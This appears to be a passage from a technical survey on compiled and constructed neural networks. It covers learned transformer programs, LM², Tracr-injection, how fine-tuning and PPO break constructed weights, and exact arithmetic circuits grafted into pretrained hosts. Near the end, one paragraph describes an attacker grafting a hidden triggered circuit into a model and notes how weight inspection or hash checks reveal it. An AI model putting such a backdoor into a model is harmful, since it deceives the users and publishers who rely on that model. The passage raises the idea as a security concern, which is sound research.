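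Rounding causes problems here too. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the conditions, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both results could count as correct. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must meet the conditions exactly. If its output meets them only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the counterexample can't invalidate another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues point out that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

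### Training networks that convert into programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restrict a network from the start so that training must produce a program, rather than analyzing the network afterward. Gradient descent finds the weights, and software then converts them into Python, which is the reverse of what Tracr does.

As in a Tracr network, every variable has its own slots in the residual stream, and feed-forward layers work as lookup tables. Each attention head reads one variable for the query, one for the key and one for the value. For each query value, a table gives the one key value to look for, and the head copies from the nearest position that has it. If no position has it, the head copies from the first position. A second type of head counts matches.

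Gradient descent can't directly make either-or choices like these, because a slight change to a weight usually leaves the choice the same. So during training, the network holds a probability distribution over the options for each choice. For example, a head might start out reading a mixture of the token and its position. A setting called the temperature is gradually lowered, which pushes each distribution toward a single option. After training, the software keeps the most likely option for each choice.

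On seven tasks from the RASP paper, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens, five of the learned programs were more than 99% accurate. A learned program that finds names of people, places and organizations in news reports scored 76.1 on the usual measure, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer. The learned programs did much worse with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, and in the hardest setting their accuracy was more than 50 points below a standard transformer's. Friedman and colleagues mostly blame the training, since they could write correct programs by hand for many of the tasks where training failed.

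The Python program computes the same function as the final network, so people can inspect or verify the program instead of the weights. The program may still be a bad one, though, like one for sorting short sequences that is about 300 lines long and relies partly on rules of thumb, such as looking for a 1 when filling the first positions and a 4 when filling later ones.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* followed this up with stricter checks. One program, which counts how often each symbol occurs, got every sampled test right, but a solver found that it outputs 6 when the input is seven copies of the same symbol. The code shows that the program counts to seven, but 7 is missing from its list of possible outputs because no training example had 7 as an answer.

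The researchers added training examples with larger counts and trained five new networks. All five were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols. This is the same kind of guarantee that Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave for their constructed arithmetic unit, over nearly the same number of inputs.

Sorting was less successful. Only one of about 30 retraining attempts produced a network that sorted all 19,530 inputs correctly. For addition, an unfinished network that still used mixtures got 90.5% of its answers completely right, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2%. A guarantee therefore must be about the final discrete network, since the network that did well during training may compute a different function.

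Even these restricted networks are hard to verify. For one counting task, the solver took about 100 minutes to cover inputs of seven tokens and didn't finish within eight hours for eight tokens. Running all 279,936 inputs of that length completed the check. The programs can also be too long to understand. Two programs that rank symbols by frequency each have about 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. The researchers could explain particular mistakes but couldn't work out the full algorithm.

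### LM²: a trained model compiled exactly

In LM², Chawla and Dhiman restrict the arithmetic of a small trained network so that a compiler can copy it into a larger language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, without rounding errors. They don't try to make the small network readable. It writes children's stories one character at a time.

The story network receives the last 16 characters and eight characters retrieved from a memory. The memory records which character followed a short context the last time that context occurred in the story. Three layers with 4,096, 2,048 and 256 units process this input, and an output layer scores 64 possible next characters.

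Every hidden unit outputs 0 or 1, depending on whether its input sum reaches a threshold. The compiler can reproduce this decision exactly in BF16 if the sum's largest and smallest possible values differ by at most 511 (see the section on machine arithmetic). The network meets this condition by design. In the first layer, each of the 24 inputs contributes a whole number between −7 and 7, so the sum has a range of at most $24\times14=336$. Later layers use *ternary* weights, which are −1, 0 or 1. Each unit in these layers has at most 500 nonzero weights and receives inputs of 0 or 1, so its sum has a range of at most 500.

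A step from 0 to 1 has no useful slope for gradient descent. Chawla and Dhiman therefore use the straight-through estimator, a common workaround. The network computes its output with the rounded weights and the steps, but the optimizer treats the rounding and the steps as smooth when it calculates adjustments. Training on 50 million characters took 73 minutes on one graphics processor.

The next stage exports the network as whole numbers. During training, each unit also rescales its sum with ordinary decimal numbers. If $z$ is the whole-number sum, the unit outputs 1 when

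$$\gamma\,\frac{s z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta\ \ge\ 0$$

where $s$ is the scale of the weights and the other letters are fixed after training. For positive $\gamma$, $s$ and $\sigma$, this is the same as

$$z\ \ge\ \frac{\mu-\beta\sigma/\gamma}{s}$$

The right side is a single number. If it is 3.4, the export can replace it with 4 without changing any decision, because $z$ is always a whole number. Rounding this way removes all the decimals.

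The compiler then turns the exported network into 40 layers, which it places before Qwen's own 24. The added layers choose the next character by comparing all 2,016 pairs of scores. These comparisons are also exact, because no two scores can differ by more than 256. A fixed table of small adjustments, rather than randomness, keeps the stories from repeating themselves.

The restrictions make the network fast to run inside the host but worse at predicting text. QwenPU, an earlier project, compiled a processor into a Qwen model and ran a small language model called stories260K on that processor as an ordinary program.

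| | QwenPU | LM² |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the story model | 260,000 | 5.7 million |
| Host tokens per character | about 25,000 | 1 |
| Bits per character, lower is better | 0.894 | 1.145 |

The last row shows how well each model predicts stories it has not seen. LM² is worse by 0.251 bits per character, so over 100 characters it gives the actual text a probability about 36 million times smaller, despite having more than 20 times as many weights. Chawla and Dhiman suspect that the short window and the on-off units cause the gap, but they didn't test each restriction separately.

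They compared the compiled network with the exported one in runs of 300 characters, and every character matched. Together with the argument about ranges, this is strong evidence that the compilation is faithful. But even a complete proof would show only that the network inside Qwen produces the same text as the exported network, whose stories become inconsistent about their characters within a few sentences. In one demonstration, Qwen introduced a dog named Barnaby, and the story network continued that he "wanted to find a new toy in his mouth".

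An acceptable story, like a good French translation, has no exact definition, so the quality of the stories can only be tested. Whether Qwen correctly starts a story can also only be tested. In one test, it sent all 30 requests for stories to the story network, but it also sent 4 of the 30 other messages there, including a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower.

### Training a network to resemble a program

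LM² copies a trained network exactly into a host. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, take an exact program and train a pretrained model to resemble it. They compile a RASP program with Tracr, run it alongside GPT-2-large on the same inputs, and compare the two residual streams after each layer of the compiled network. A learned matrix $P$ translates GPT-2's vector $h$ into the format of the compiled vector $c$, and training reduces

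$$1-\cos(Ph,\,c)$$

This is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. Two other terms reward correct answers and keep the model's behavior on ordinary text close to the original.

On inputs like those in training, the resulting models recognized balanced brackets with 99.9% accuracy, counted letters with 99.2% and added numbers with 95.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning without the program did slightly better on all three. Inputs of other kinds are more revealing:

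| Test | Trained to resemble the program | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, strings three times as long | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets, almost balanced strings | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Addition with carries through several columns | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition of four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Counting, strings three times as long | 2.8% | 3.5% |

The method clearly helped with brackets. It did not transfer the algorithm for addition, because the trained network handled long carries worse than short ones, and a correct adder handles both equally well.

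The model uses what it learned from the program. Adding noise to the part of the residual stream that holds the program's variables damaged its answers much more than adding noise in random directions. But Sun and Toneva point out that a network can match a proposed algorithm in this way without implementing it.

A high cosine similarity also does not guarantee that GPT-2 inherits the original program's correctness. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so a variable's vector can have the right direction but the wrong length. Training also measures it only on sampled inputs. Extending the program's proof to GPT-2 would require showing that, for every permitted input, the difference between the two vectors stays below the margin of the next decision.

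## What gradient training does to constructed weights

A margin also limits how far training can move a constructed network's weights before a proof about the network stops applying. For example, a unit may output 1 if the weighted sum of its $k$ input bits reaches a threshold. If the weights are whole numbers, so is the sum, and a designer can put the threshold halfway between two whole numbers so that every possible sum is at least 1/2 away from it.

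Suppose training changes each weight and the threshold by at most $\delta$. No input is larger than 1, so the distance between the sum and the threshold changes by at most $(k+1)\delta$. No decision can change as long as

$$\delta<\frac{1}{2(k+1)}$$

The limit is 1/6 for an AND of two bits and about 0.001 for 500 inputs, the most that a unit in the later layers of LM² uses. If the optimizer can also change weights that are zero, inputs with zero weights count too. A unit in LM²'s second layer could connect to all 4,096 units of the first, which lowers the limit to about 0.0001.

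This is the worst case, in which all the changes push the sum in the same direction. Independent random changes would mostly cancel. With 500 inputs and a typical change of 0.001 per weight, the sum would move by only about 0.02. But gradient descent makes the changes that affect the output most, so they can easily add up. Adam, a widely used optimizer, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate in its first step. With a learning rate of 0.0003, four such steps in the same direction exceed the limit for 500 inputs.

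Below the limit, a threshold unit still outputs exactly 0 or 1, so the next layer receives the same bits as before, and the calculation covers networks of any depth. It doesn't extend this way to the ReLU gates that Bates uses, because ReLU turns −0.01 into 0 but leaves 0.01 and 0.99 unchanged. If both inputs of an AND gate are too low by the same small amount, the output is too low by twice that amount, as in the half adder. In a tree of such gates ten levels deep, an error of 0.001 in every input can turn the final 1 into a 0. Changed weights add new errors at every level.

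Wei and colleagues round after each layer, which stops the errors from growing. But rounding, like the on-off units in LM², provides no useful gradient for training.

### Fine-tuning compiled networks

Bates leaves open whether further training on particular inputs would produce shortcuts that the general construction doesn't have. Jain, Kirk and colleagues had already seen this happen in Tracr networks in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023). They compiled two programs into networks, then fine-tuned each network by training it further on a new task. One program counted the a's in a string, and the new task was to count the b's. The other found the fifth-largest letter, and the new task was to find the letter at a different rank.

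The compiled weights were so sparse that training was unstable, with sudden spikes in the gradient. To prevent this, Jain and colleagues added random noise with a scale of 0.001 to the weights before training, which didn't reduce accuracy. They also used gradient descent with momentum, because optimizers that adapt the step size to each weight, such as Adam, made the instability worse.

In some runs, the training data contained a misleading cue. Every string had, say, one more b than a's, so the network could keep counting a's and add 1. The table shows accuracy on the new tasks after 10,000 training steps, always on test strings without the cue:

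| Learning rate | Counting, no cue in training | Counting, cue always in training | Ranking, no cue in training | Ranking, cue always in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 37.8% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 0.2% | 52.6% | 14.4% |
| 0.001 | 27.2% | 2.2% | 28.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.0001 | 28.7% | 0.2% | 91.1% | 88.6% |

When every training string had the cue, the counting networks relied on it completely, and their accuracy on test strings with the cue was at least 94% at every learning rate. At the higher learning rates, a few counterexamples in training were enough to prevent this reliance. At a learning rate of 0.01, a network trained with the cue in 80% of its strings scored 97.0% on strings without it, but a network trained with the cue in 90% scored 39.3%.

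The effect on the original counting mechanism depended on the learning rate. At 0.001, attention still went to the a's, and the network failed to learn the new task. At 0.01, without the cue, the network learned to attend to b's as well and never gave the right count of a's in the test. Training it on the old task again, at a rate of only 0.0001, quickly restored the old ability, so the mechanism was still there but masked. After training at 0.1, the same procedure no longer restored it.

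Jain and colleagues call such a mask a *wrapper*, a small change on top of a mechanism that otherwise stays the same. Wrappers can be tiny. Deleting a single weight from a network trained with the cue raised its accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 percentage points. The researchers found the same pattern in ordinary trained networks, where removing 5 to 15 neurons restored performance on an old counting task.

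The ranking program was easier to damage. Its first block sorts the letters and its last block reads off the one at the required rank. The lowest learning rate changed only the reading step, but the three higher rates all damaged the sorting, so the network that reached 99.3% at a rate of 0.1 must have found a different method. A rate that only masked one program therefore destroyed part of another, and no single learning rate is safe for compiled networks in general.

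Even a masked mechanism can't support a guarantee, because the specification is about the network's output. A network that counts a's internally but outputs something else violates that specification. Its behavior is also hard to predict, since a little more training can remove the wrapper.

### Reinforcement learning on written weights

Networks written by language models were far more fragile. Lehmann took networks that three OpenAI models had written for six families of puzzle games and trained them further with PPO. Their success rate on held-out levels fell from 50% to 1%, and nearly all of the drop came at the very start of training. In one set of runs, the success rate of GPT-6 Astra's networks fell from 61% to 2% after the first update.

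To find out why, Lehmann added random noise to the weights, measured relative to their typical size in each matrix:

| Change to the weights | Fixed network | Network of the writer's own design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 95% |
| Noise of $10^{-7}$ | 31% | 72% |
| Noise of $10^{-4}$ | 5% | 44% |
| PPO, first 16,000 game steps | 4% | not tested |
| Random change of the same size as PPO's | 6% | not tested |

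A random weight change of the same size did about as much damage as PPO training. The size of the change therefore broke the networks, rather than any particular behavior PPO trained into them.

Noise of $10^{-7}$ is about as small as the gaps between neighboring float32 numbers near 1. Most of its effect came from weights that had been exactly zero. When Lehmann added noise only to the nonzero weights, success fell only to 45%. The best action typically led the second-best by 99% of its own score, so the errors must grow inside the network to change its choice. The fixed network repeats one layer 128 times per move, which probably contributes. If each repetition increased an error by 10%, the error would end up about 200,000 times as large.

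Lehmann then asked the language models for weights that keep working under noise of $10^{-3}$, and told them to avoid exact cancellations, exact zeros and very large weights. Two of the three models produced such weights. Astra's new networks solved 60% of held-out levels without noise and 53% with noise. They tolerated about 10,000 times as much noise as the standard networks.

PPO still broke the robust networks, whose success across the three models fell from 48% to 10% after the first update. Relative to the size of the weights, this update was 10 to 100 times larger than for the standard networks. A likely reason is that the robust networks have smaller weights, so a step of the same absolute size matters more. In the matrix that changed most, the update was typically about $10^{-2}$, and random noise of that size leaves Astra's robust networks with 10% success and GPT-6.1 Sol's with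 4%.

These experiments were a hard test because PPO picks actions at random according to their scores during training, and the written networks were not designed for that. They solved 70% of the practice levels when they always took the highest-scoring action in exact float32, but only 36% under training conditions. In half of the game families, most of the written networks hardly worked before training, so the result depends on three or four families. Lehmann also didn't try supervised fine-tuning, where the network learns from examples of correct moves. The results show that standard PPO destroys these networks, but a gentler method might not.

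### Older networks built from rules

Researchers successfully trained constructed networks in the 1990s. KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) turns logical rules into a network's layout and starting weights, then trains the network on examples. Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik (1990), in *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, used it to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. Their rules were only roughly right, and training adjusted them until the network classified the sequences properly. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, describe the aim as a hybrid that is better than either rules or learning from examples alone.

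This is consistent with Lehmann's results, because KBANN had no guarantee to preserve. Training can make a network built from roughly correct rules classify more accurately, but it can only leave a correct adder's results unchanged or make some of them wrong.

As Lehmann notes, Omlin and Giles showed in 1996 that finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states and no other memory, can be programmed stably into recurrent networks. Without stability, a small error could grow from step to step until the network is in the wrong state.

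A steep but smooth function can prevent this. Take

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(x-1/2)}}$$

Applying the function repeatedly takes 0.8 to about 0.95, then to 0.99, and the result settles near 0.993. Starting from 0.2, the result falls to about 0.007. Near 0.993 and 0.007, each application makes a small error about 14 times smaller. Unlike a hard threshold, the function has a nonzero slope everywhere, so gradient descent can in principle adjust the weights.

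However, the slope is very small. By the chain rule, a step that shrinks an error by a factor of 14 shrinks the gradient by the same factor, so after ten steps only about three trillionths of the gradient is left. Shrinking errors therefore makes such a network reliable over long inputs but also hard to train on them.

### Whether training finds constructed solutions

Constructed solutions would not need protection during training if an optimizer could find them by itself. AdderBoard, a leaderboard that Papailiopoulos maintains, shows how small a transformer people have trained to add. It began when he asked two coding agents to train the smallest one they could. Claude Code returned one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Several researchers then noticed that accuracy dropped sharply below about 800 parameters. The 62-parameter adder still got every test sum right, so the drop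 does not mark a limit of training.

The trained adder is still about six times as large as the smallest hand-coded one. It is also only partly a product of training, because its builder chose a layout that already suited the task. For example, the codes for all ten digits lie on an arc of a circle described by three numbers, so the optimizer only had to find those three numbers instead of a separate code for each digit. Much of the progress on trained adders came from building in such structure, along with better training schedules.

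Conway's Game of Life is a simpler case. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead. It will be alive in the next step if it has exactly three live neighbors, or if it is alive now and has two. Count each live neighbor as 2 and the cell itself as 1, and call the total $s$. The cell will be alive exactly when $s$ is 5, 6 or 7, which four ReLU units can test:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s-4)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-7)+\mathrm{ReLU}(s-8)$$

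According to Lehmann, Springer and Kenyon found in 2021 that the smallest networks able to compute Conway's Game of Life rarely learn it. Lehmann also cites work from 2016 in which gradient descent rarely found programs that an ordinary search found.

Lehmann's experiments support the same conclusion. The networks that Astra designed itself solved 89% of held-out levels with the weights Astra wrote. When Lehmann kept the layouts but trained the weights from random starting values, the networks solved 1%. In nine of the 20 layouts, at least 99% of the weights received no gradient at the start of training, because an early unit was stuck at a constant value. The fixed network is easier to train, but after training on the levels the language models had seen, it solved only 11% of held-out levels, compared with 56% with Astra's written weights. This comparison isn't quite fair, since Astra could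 read the game's rules and the optimizer had only examples.

Shaw and colleagues tested more precisely what keeps training from finding a known algorithm. They used their ALTA programs for parity. In some runs, the network received *step-by-step supervision*. Instead of learning only from the final answer, its feed-forward layers learned to reproduce every update that the program makes to its variables. The compiler set all the other weights. The training strings had up to 20 bits, and the test also included strings of 21 to 40 bits:

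| What the network learned from | Up to 20 bits | More than 20 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of a bit-by-bit program with relative positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Steps of a bit-by-bit program with absolute positions | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Steps of a program that counts the ones | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Final answers only, eight kinds of transformer | 100% | 49–65% | 48–52% |

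Guessing would give 50%. With absolute positions, the network never learned what to do at position 21 or later, since no training string was that long. The counting program has a similar problem with numbers of ones that did not appear in training. Only the version in which each bit looks at its left neighbor uses the same few rules at every position, and it worked on all lengths.

Transformers trained only on final answers behaved at best like the counting program. They could handle a longer string only if they had seen its number of ones before. This was true even of a 40-layer network that reused its weights in every layer and so could have run the bit-by-bit program, which has only 7 rules, compared with 31 for counting up to 20. Training seemed to produce the solution that needed the fewest layers rather than the fewest rules. On SCAN, the benchmark of simple commands, using up to 256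 encoder and 256 decoder layers didn't help either.

Shaw and colleagues also proved when training would leave a compiled solution unchanged. A set of rules is *minimal* for some training data if removing any rule, or any condition from a rule, would change the result for at least one training example. If the rules are minimal, slightly changing any single weight of the compiled feed-forward layer will increase the training loss. If they aren't, at least one nonzero weight has no effect on the results for these examples, and training would shrink it because the loss in the theorem includes a penalty for large weights.

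The bit-by-bit program, for instance, has a rule for combining two 1s into a 0. If no training string has more than a single 1, the program never uses this rule, and the penalty slowly erases it. If the penalty shrank a weight of 1 by 0.001% per step, then after about 100 steps the change would exceed the limit of 0.001 from the start of this section. The rarest cases, such as a carry through ten columns, are therefore most at risk, and tests on typical inputs are least likely to reveal the damage.

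The theorem assumes step-by-step supervision and covers changes to only one weight at a time, so changing several weights together might still lower the loss. It also doesn't establish whether training from random weights would reach the compiled solution.

### Keeping a guarantee during training

The simplest remedy is to *freeze* the constructed weights, so that training changes only the rest of the network. The frozen weights have to be excluded from the optimizer. Setting their gradients to zero isn't enough, because many optimizers apply a penalty that shrinks every weight regardless of its gradient. After training, one can check that the frozen weights are unchanged by comparing them with the originals bit by bit.

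Freezing a circuit preserves every theorem about what it computes from its inputs, but training can still change those inputs. The layers before a frozen adder may start to send it 0.9 instead of 1, and the layers after it may learn to ignore the result. The wrappers that Jain and colleagues found show that a small change can mask a mechanism that still works. The same risks apply to frozen circuits inside language models.

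A second remedy is to let training change the weights and then verify the network again. This preserves the specification rather than the weights, so it works however the optimizer has changed them. If an update fails the check, one can go back to the last version that passed. Verifying a taxi network again in this way showed that the correction had broken its fuel requirement.

The work needed to restore a guarantee after training depends on the proof. The exhaustive check of the 8-bit arithmetic unit takes 4.5 seconds, so repeating it after each of 10,000 updates would take 12.5 hours. If only the final network needs a guarantee, one check at the end is enough. Larger circuits are harder to recheck. The short proof for a long adder needs exact bits, so it no longer applies if training makes a half adder output 0.97 instead of 1. The guarantee then requires either a proof that the errors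 stay small through the whole chain or rounding steps placed between the parts before training starts.

The third remedy is to *constrain the updates*. After each step, the software could reset any weight that has moved too far to the nearest value within the limit of $1/(2(k+1))$. Every threshold unit would then keep all its decisions, and the proof would still hold without a new check. But the hidden layers would also compute exactly what they did before training, so this constraint is useful only for protecting parts that are meant to stay the same.

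Lehmann tried looser constraints, including a version of PPO that changed only weights that were already nonzero and penalized the network for departing from its original choices. Its networks ended at 8 to 10% success, compared with 1% for standard PPO and 50% before training. Plain gradient descent with a very small learning rate ended at 22 to 25%, although it changed the weights by only about four parts in 100 million overall. Lehmann compared 132 combinations of game family, language model, training method and reward, and the trained network never beat both the written network it started from and a network trained from random weights. Changing only the nonzero weights preserves the circuit's layout, and the penalty keeps its choices similar on the states that come up in training, but neither ensures that any particular decision stays correct.

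## Exact circuits inside pretrained language models

A *graft* is a constructed circuit added to the weights of a pretrained language model, the *host*. Sah's arithmetic circuits are the most thoroughly tested example. They add, subtract and multiply whole numbers of up to six digits, though the two factors in a multiplication can have at most seven digits in total. The *trigger*, the condition that activates the circuit, is an equals sign after a complete expression such as "348 × 29". The circuit then raises the scores of the correct digits so far that the host must output them. After the last digit, the circuit stops acting and the host continues the sentence.

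One host, Granite 4.2 3B, is an ordinary transformer with 40 layers. The other, Qwen 3.5 4B, has 32 layers, 24 of which use a recurrent mechanism called Gated DeltaNet instead of attention. The simple gates from Bates's library would not work in either host.

### Cancelling an unknown scale

Bates's AND gate, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, subtracts the 1 through a bias, but the feed-forward layers of these host models have no biases. A designer can instead store a constant 1 in a separate slot. Normalization then multiplies every slot, including this one, by the same factor $\lambda$, which can vary more than 250-fold. The circuit therefore receives $\lambda$ in place of 1 and $\lambda x$ in place of $x$, and has to recover $x$ from them.

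One layer is not enough to decide whether $x$ exceeds a threshold. A feed-forward layer in these models computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through the activation function SiLU, and multiplies the result by the other. Both sums shrink in proportion to $\lambda$, so the output shrinks at least as fast as $\lambda^2$. Sah concludes that no single layer can output 1 for "above the threshold" at every scale.

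The solution is a bank of gates with different sensitivities. Let $r=\lambda$ be the constant after normalization and $v=\lambda x$ the value. Substituting $t=e^u r$ gives

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\mathrm{SiLU}(-e^{u}r)\,(-e^{u}v)\,du=\frac{v}{r}\int_0^\infty\frac{t}{e^t+1}\,dt=\frac{\pi^2}{12}\cdot\frac{v}{r}$$

The scale cancels because $v/r=x$. The circuit replaces the integral with a sum over gates, each about 1.73 times as sensitive as the one before. If $\lambda$ grows by a factor of 1.73, each gate outputs what its more sensitive neighbor output before, and the sum stays the same. Covering a 250-fold range therefore takes only about ten extra gates. In exact real arithmetic, the spacing between gates changes the result by less than 7 parts in a million.

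To implement a threshold, one layer computes a number that is clearly positive above the threshold and almost zero below it. The next layer uses a bank of gates to divide this number by itself. The result is 1 above the threshold and close to 0 below it, where the number is too small to activate any gate in the bank.

When Sah replaced the banks with gates adjusted to one typical scale, accuracy on arithmetic fell from 96.7% to 8.3% in Granite and from 99.7% to 20.0% in Qwen. Both models scored higher than this without any circuit.

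### Moving numbers between tokens

Granite encodes positions by rotating pairs of entries in the queries and keys, each pair at its own speed. For a head that looks a fixed number of tokens back, the score of a token $\delta$ places away from the right one is proportional to

$$S(\delta)=\sum_m w_m\cos(\omega_m\delta)$$

The designer chooses the weights $w_m$ so that $S(0)=1$. Many of the rotations are so slow that they hardly change over a thousand tokens, and with positive weights alone, wrong positions still score 0.61 or more. Sah makes some weights negative, which lowers the score of every wrong position within 1,024 tokens to −0.355 or less.

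Tokens that carry no number for the circuit have a key of zero, so they score 0, which is below a match and above every mismatch, like the null key in Wei and colleagues' lookup. If there is no number at the right place, the head attends to these tokens, including the querying token itself. If there is one, the head fetches it together with the constant 1 from the same token, and another bank of gates divides out the scale. With positive weights only, Granite's accuracy dropped to 15.0%. The bound of −0.355 doesn't cover prompts with other numbers more than 1,024 tokens away.

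In Qwen, the circuit leaves all eight attention layers alone and uses 12 of the Gated DeltaNet layers. Such a layer carries a memory matrix $M$ from token to token and updates it by

$$M_t=g\,M_{t-1}+\beta\,k\,\big(v-g\,M_{t-1}^{\top}k\big)^{\top}$$

where $g$ is the fraction of the old memory that remains, $\beta$ is the strength of the new entry, $k$ its key and $v$ its value. Sah sets $g$ to exactly 0, so the memory never interferes. The layer also contains a short convolution, which reads the current token and the three before it. A chain of such layers can move a number by up to nine tokens.

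### Making room in the residual stream

A pretrained model has no empty slots. Sah measured how the host's vectors vary and found some variation in every direction, so freeing $K$ dimensions always loses information. The loss is at least the sum of the $K$ smallest variances. The damage to Granite was severe:

| Where the circuit goes | Perplexity | Correct arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No circuit | 14.30 | 15.67% |
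| Existing slots | 44,801 | 1.67% |
| Existing directions, chosen by their variance | 1,743 | 97.50% |
| 1,140 additional slots | 14.30 | 97.08% |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In the third row, the arithmetic works, but the model's ability to predict text is ruined. Clearing even 48 of Granite's 2,560 dimensions disturbed its predictions at least 43 times as much as adding 1,140 new ones. Vergara-Browne and Soto also put their program into existing dimensions, but they trained the model to recover its abilities.

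Adding slots causes a smaller problem. In Granite, 1,140 nearly empty slots lower the root mean square that normalization divides by, so the host's own numbers come out about 20% too large. Sah corrects this by multiplying the host's normalization weights by $\sqrt{2560/3700}$, or 0.83. For Qwen, which gets 2,555 new slots, the factor is 0.71. Without the correction, Qwen's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 93.0% to 38.5%. Adding slots without a circuit did not change arithmetic performance, so the improvement comes from the circuit itself.

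### Writing the answer in the right tokens

Granite has tokens for numbers of up to three digits, but Sah's first circuit for it wrote one digit at a time. With this circuit, Granite's score on 60 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K test fell from 68.3% to 36.7%.

Granite now gave wrong answers to 19 problems it had previously solved, although the circuit had calculated correctly in 18 of them. Numbers split into separate digits had been rare in Granite's training text except around decimal points, so in five cases it turned results such as 64 into 6.4. In nine it copied the wrong part of a number, for example by continuing with 2 × 8 after the circuit had written 80. In four it called correct results wrong ("5 * 250 = 1250? Wait, that's wrong"). The unmodified Granite made the same kinds of mistakes when Sah gave it text with the numbers split into single digits.

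The final circuit groups digits in threes from the right, so 1245 becomes 1 and 245. With this change, Granite solved 70.0% of the 60 problems. A correct adder can therefore make a language model worse at arithmetic problems if the adder's specification omits how numbers must be split into tokens for that model.

### Accuracy and cost

The first two rows come from the BF16 runs on Sah's 1,200 problems:

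| | Granite before | Granite after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number in the answer is right | 15.67% | 97.08% | 47.33% | 99.50% |
| Digits written by the circuit are right | – | 99.17% | – | 100% |
| Result inside a sentence that then continues | 26% | 98% | 42% | 100% |
| GSM8K, all 1,319 problems | 73.16% | 74.15% | 75.59% | 76.35% |
| Graphics memory | 6.83 GiB | 7.89 GiB | 7.94 GiB | 10.65 GiB |

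The difference between the first two rows comes mostly from what the host model writes after the circuit stops. For "10+ -8=", the circuit in Qwen wrote 2 and stopped, and Qwen then added a 0. All seven wrong answers that Sah traced in Qwen had this cause. Granite sometimes repeated part of the question after the answer, turning 5227 into 522784. Such errors are rare in full sentences, where the host can continue with words. A proof about the circuit would cover the digits the circuit writes, but not what the host adds after them.

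In a broader test with 3,000 problems in eight formats, accuracy was 94.07% for Granite and 96.60% for Qwen. Many of the errors came from two formats that Sah had included as stress tests, one with an opening parenthesis and one without spaces. In a problem without spaces, such as "888+-25=", the tokenizer merges "+-" into a single token that the circuit doesn't recognize, so the circuit does nothing and the host answers alone. The user gets no warning, because the host's answer looks just like the circuit's.

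For comparison, Sah fine-tuned both hosts on 12,800 arithmetic examples with LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices. Granite reached 42.2% and Qwen 61.7%. Neither could continue a sentence fluently after a result. It isn't clear that fine-tuning helped Qwen, since the unmodified model scored 47.3% in one of Sah's tests and 73.7% in another. The training lasted only 400 steps, so the comparison is weak evidence of what more training could achieve.

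The circuits have only 1.33 million nonzero weights in Granite and 2.39 million in Qwen. In a standard checkpoint, the wider matrices consist almost entirely of zeros and nearly double Granite's memory use, to 13.55 GiB, while raising Qwen's to 19.09 GiB. Sah avoids most of this increase by storing the circuit separately and computing only its nonzero parts, which gives the figures in the table. Reading a 2,048-token prompt then takes 130 milliseconds instead of 96 in Granite, and 434 instead of 291 in Qwen.

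### Whether the host stays the same

Sah chose seven tests for each host in advance and set the largest acceptable loss on each beforehand. A graft passed a test if the results ruled out a larger loss with 95% confidence. Both hosts passed all seven. Six of the tests covered word problems, science, general knowledge, logic, medical questions with more than 2,000 tokens of context, and the prediction of program code. The seventh pools the results of five others, so it isn't independent evidence.

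A model can pass even if its outputs have changed. On the medical questions, Qwen's score went from 49.6% to 48.8%, and the test could not rule out a true loss of 2.6 points. When Sah had the models write 48 tokens in response to each of 80 prompts, Granite wrote exactly the same text as before in 40 cases and Qwen in 62. The circuit was inactive here, but the wider vectors round differently, which can change the chosen token when two are nearly tied.

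A larger test of the trigger used 11,134 inputs, none of which set off a circuit. Of these, 600 were for a separate logic circuit and 10,534 were for the arithmetic circuit. The arithmetic inputs included 5,000 from real news, medical abstracts, code and other text. The rest were near misses such as decimals, dates, chains of operations and numbers with more than six digits. If real inputs resembled this mixture, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in 10,000 would trigger the arithmetic circuit by mistake.

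Sah arrived at the trigger's rules partly by testing. An earlier version acted on all 50 expressions that had a dollar sign before the first number but no other, and a new guard prevents this. Without the guards, the circuits acted on 27% of near misses in Granite and 36% in Qwen. Nobody has shown that the list of guards is complete.

Sah also warns that an attacker could graft a harmful circuit that stays just as silent until its trigger appears. The circuit would barely affect scores on ordinary benchmarks. Inspecting the weights could reveal it, because a graft leaves unusual matrix sizes and blocks of zeros. Comparing the checkpoint's hash with the publisher's would also reveal the change.

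### Which results are theorems

| Result | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|
| A bank of gates recovers a value at any scale in its range | Proved over the real numbers, with an error bound |
| An attention head fetches the right number from up to 1,024 tokens away | Proved over the real numbers, with an error bound |
| Carries are correct in float32 and TF32 | Proved for machine arithmetic |
| A circuit that is off outputs exactly zero | Proved for machine arithmetic, for two ways of computing SiLU |
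| The logic circuit evaluates formulas correctly | Exhaustively checked in three phrasings |
| Carries are correct in BF16 | Tested |
| The complete arithmetic circuit gives the right answer | Tested |
| The trigger stays off in other text | Tested |
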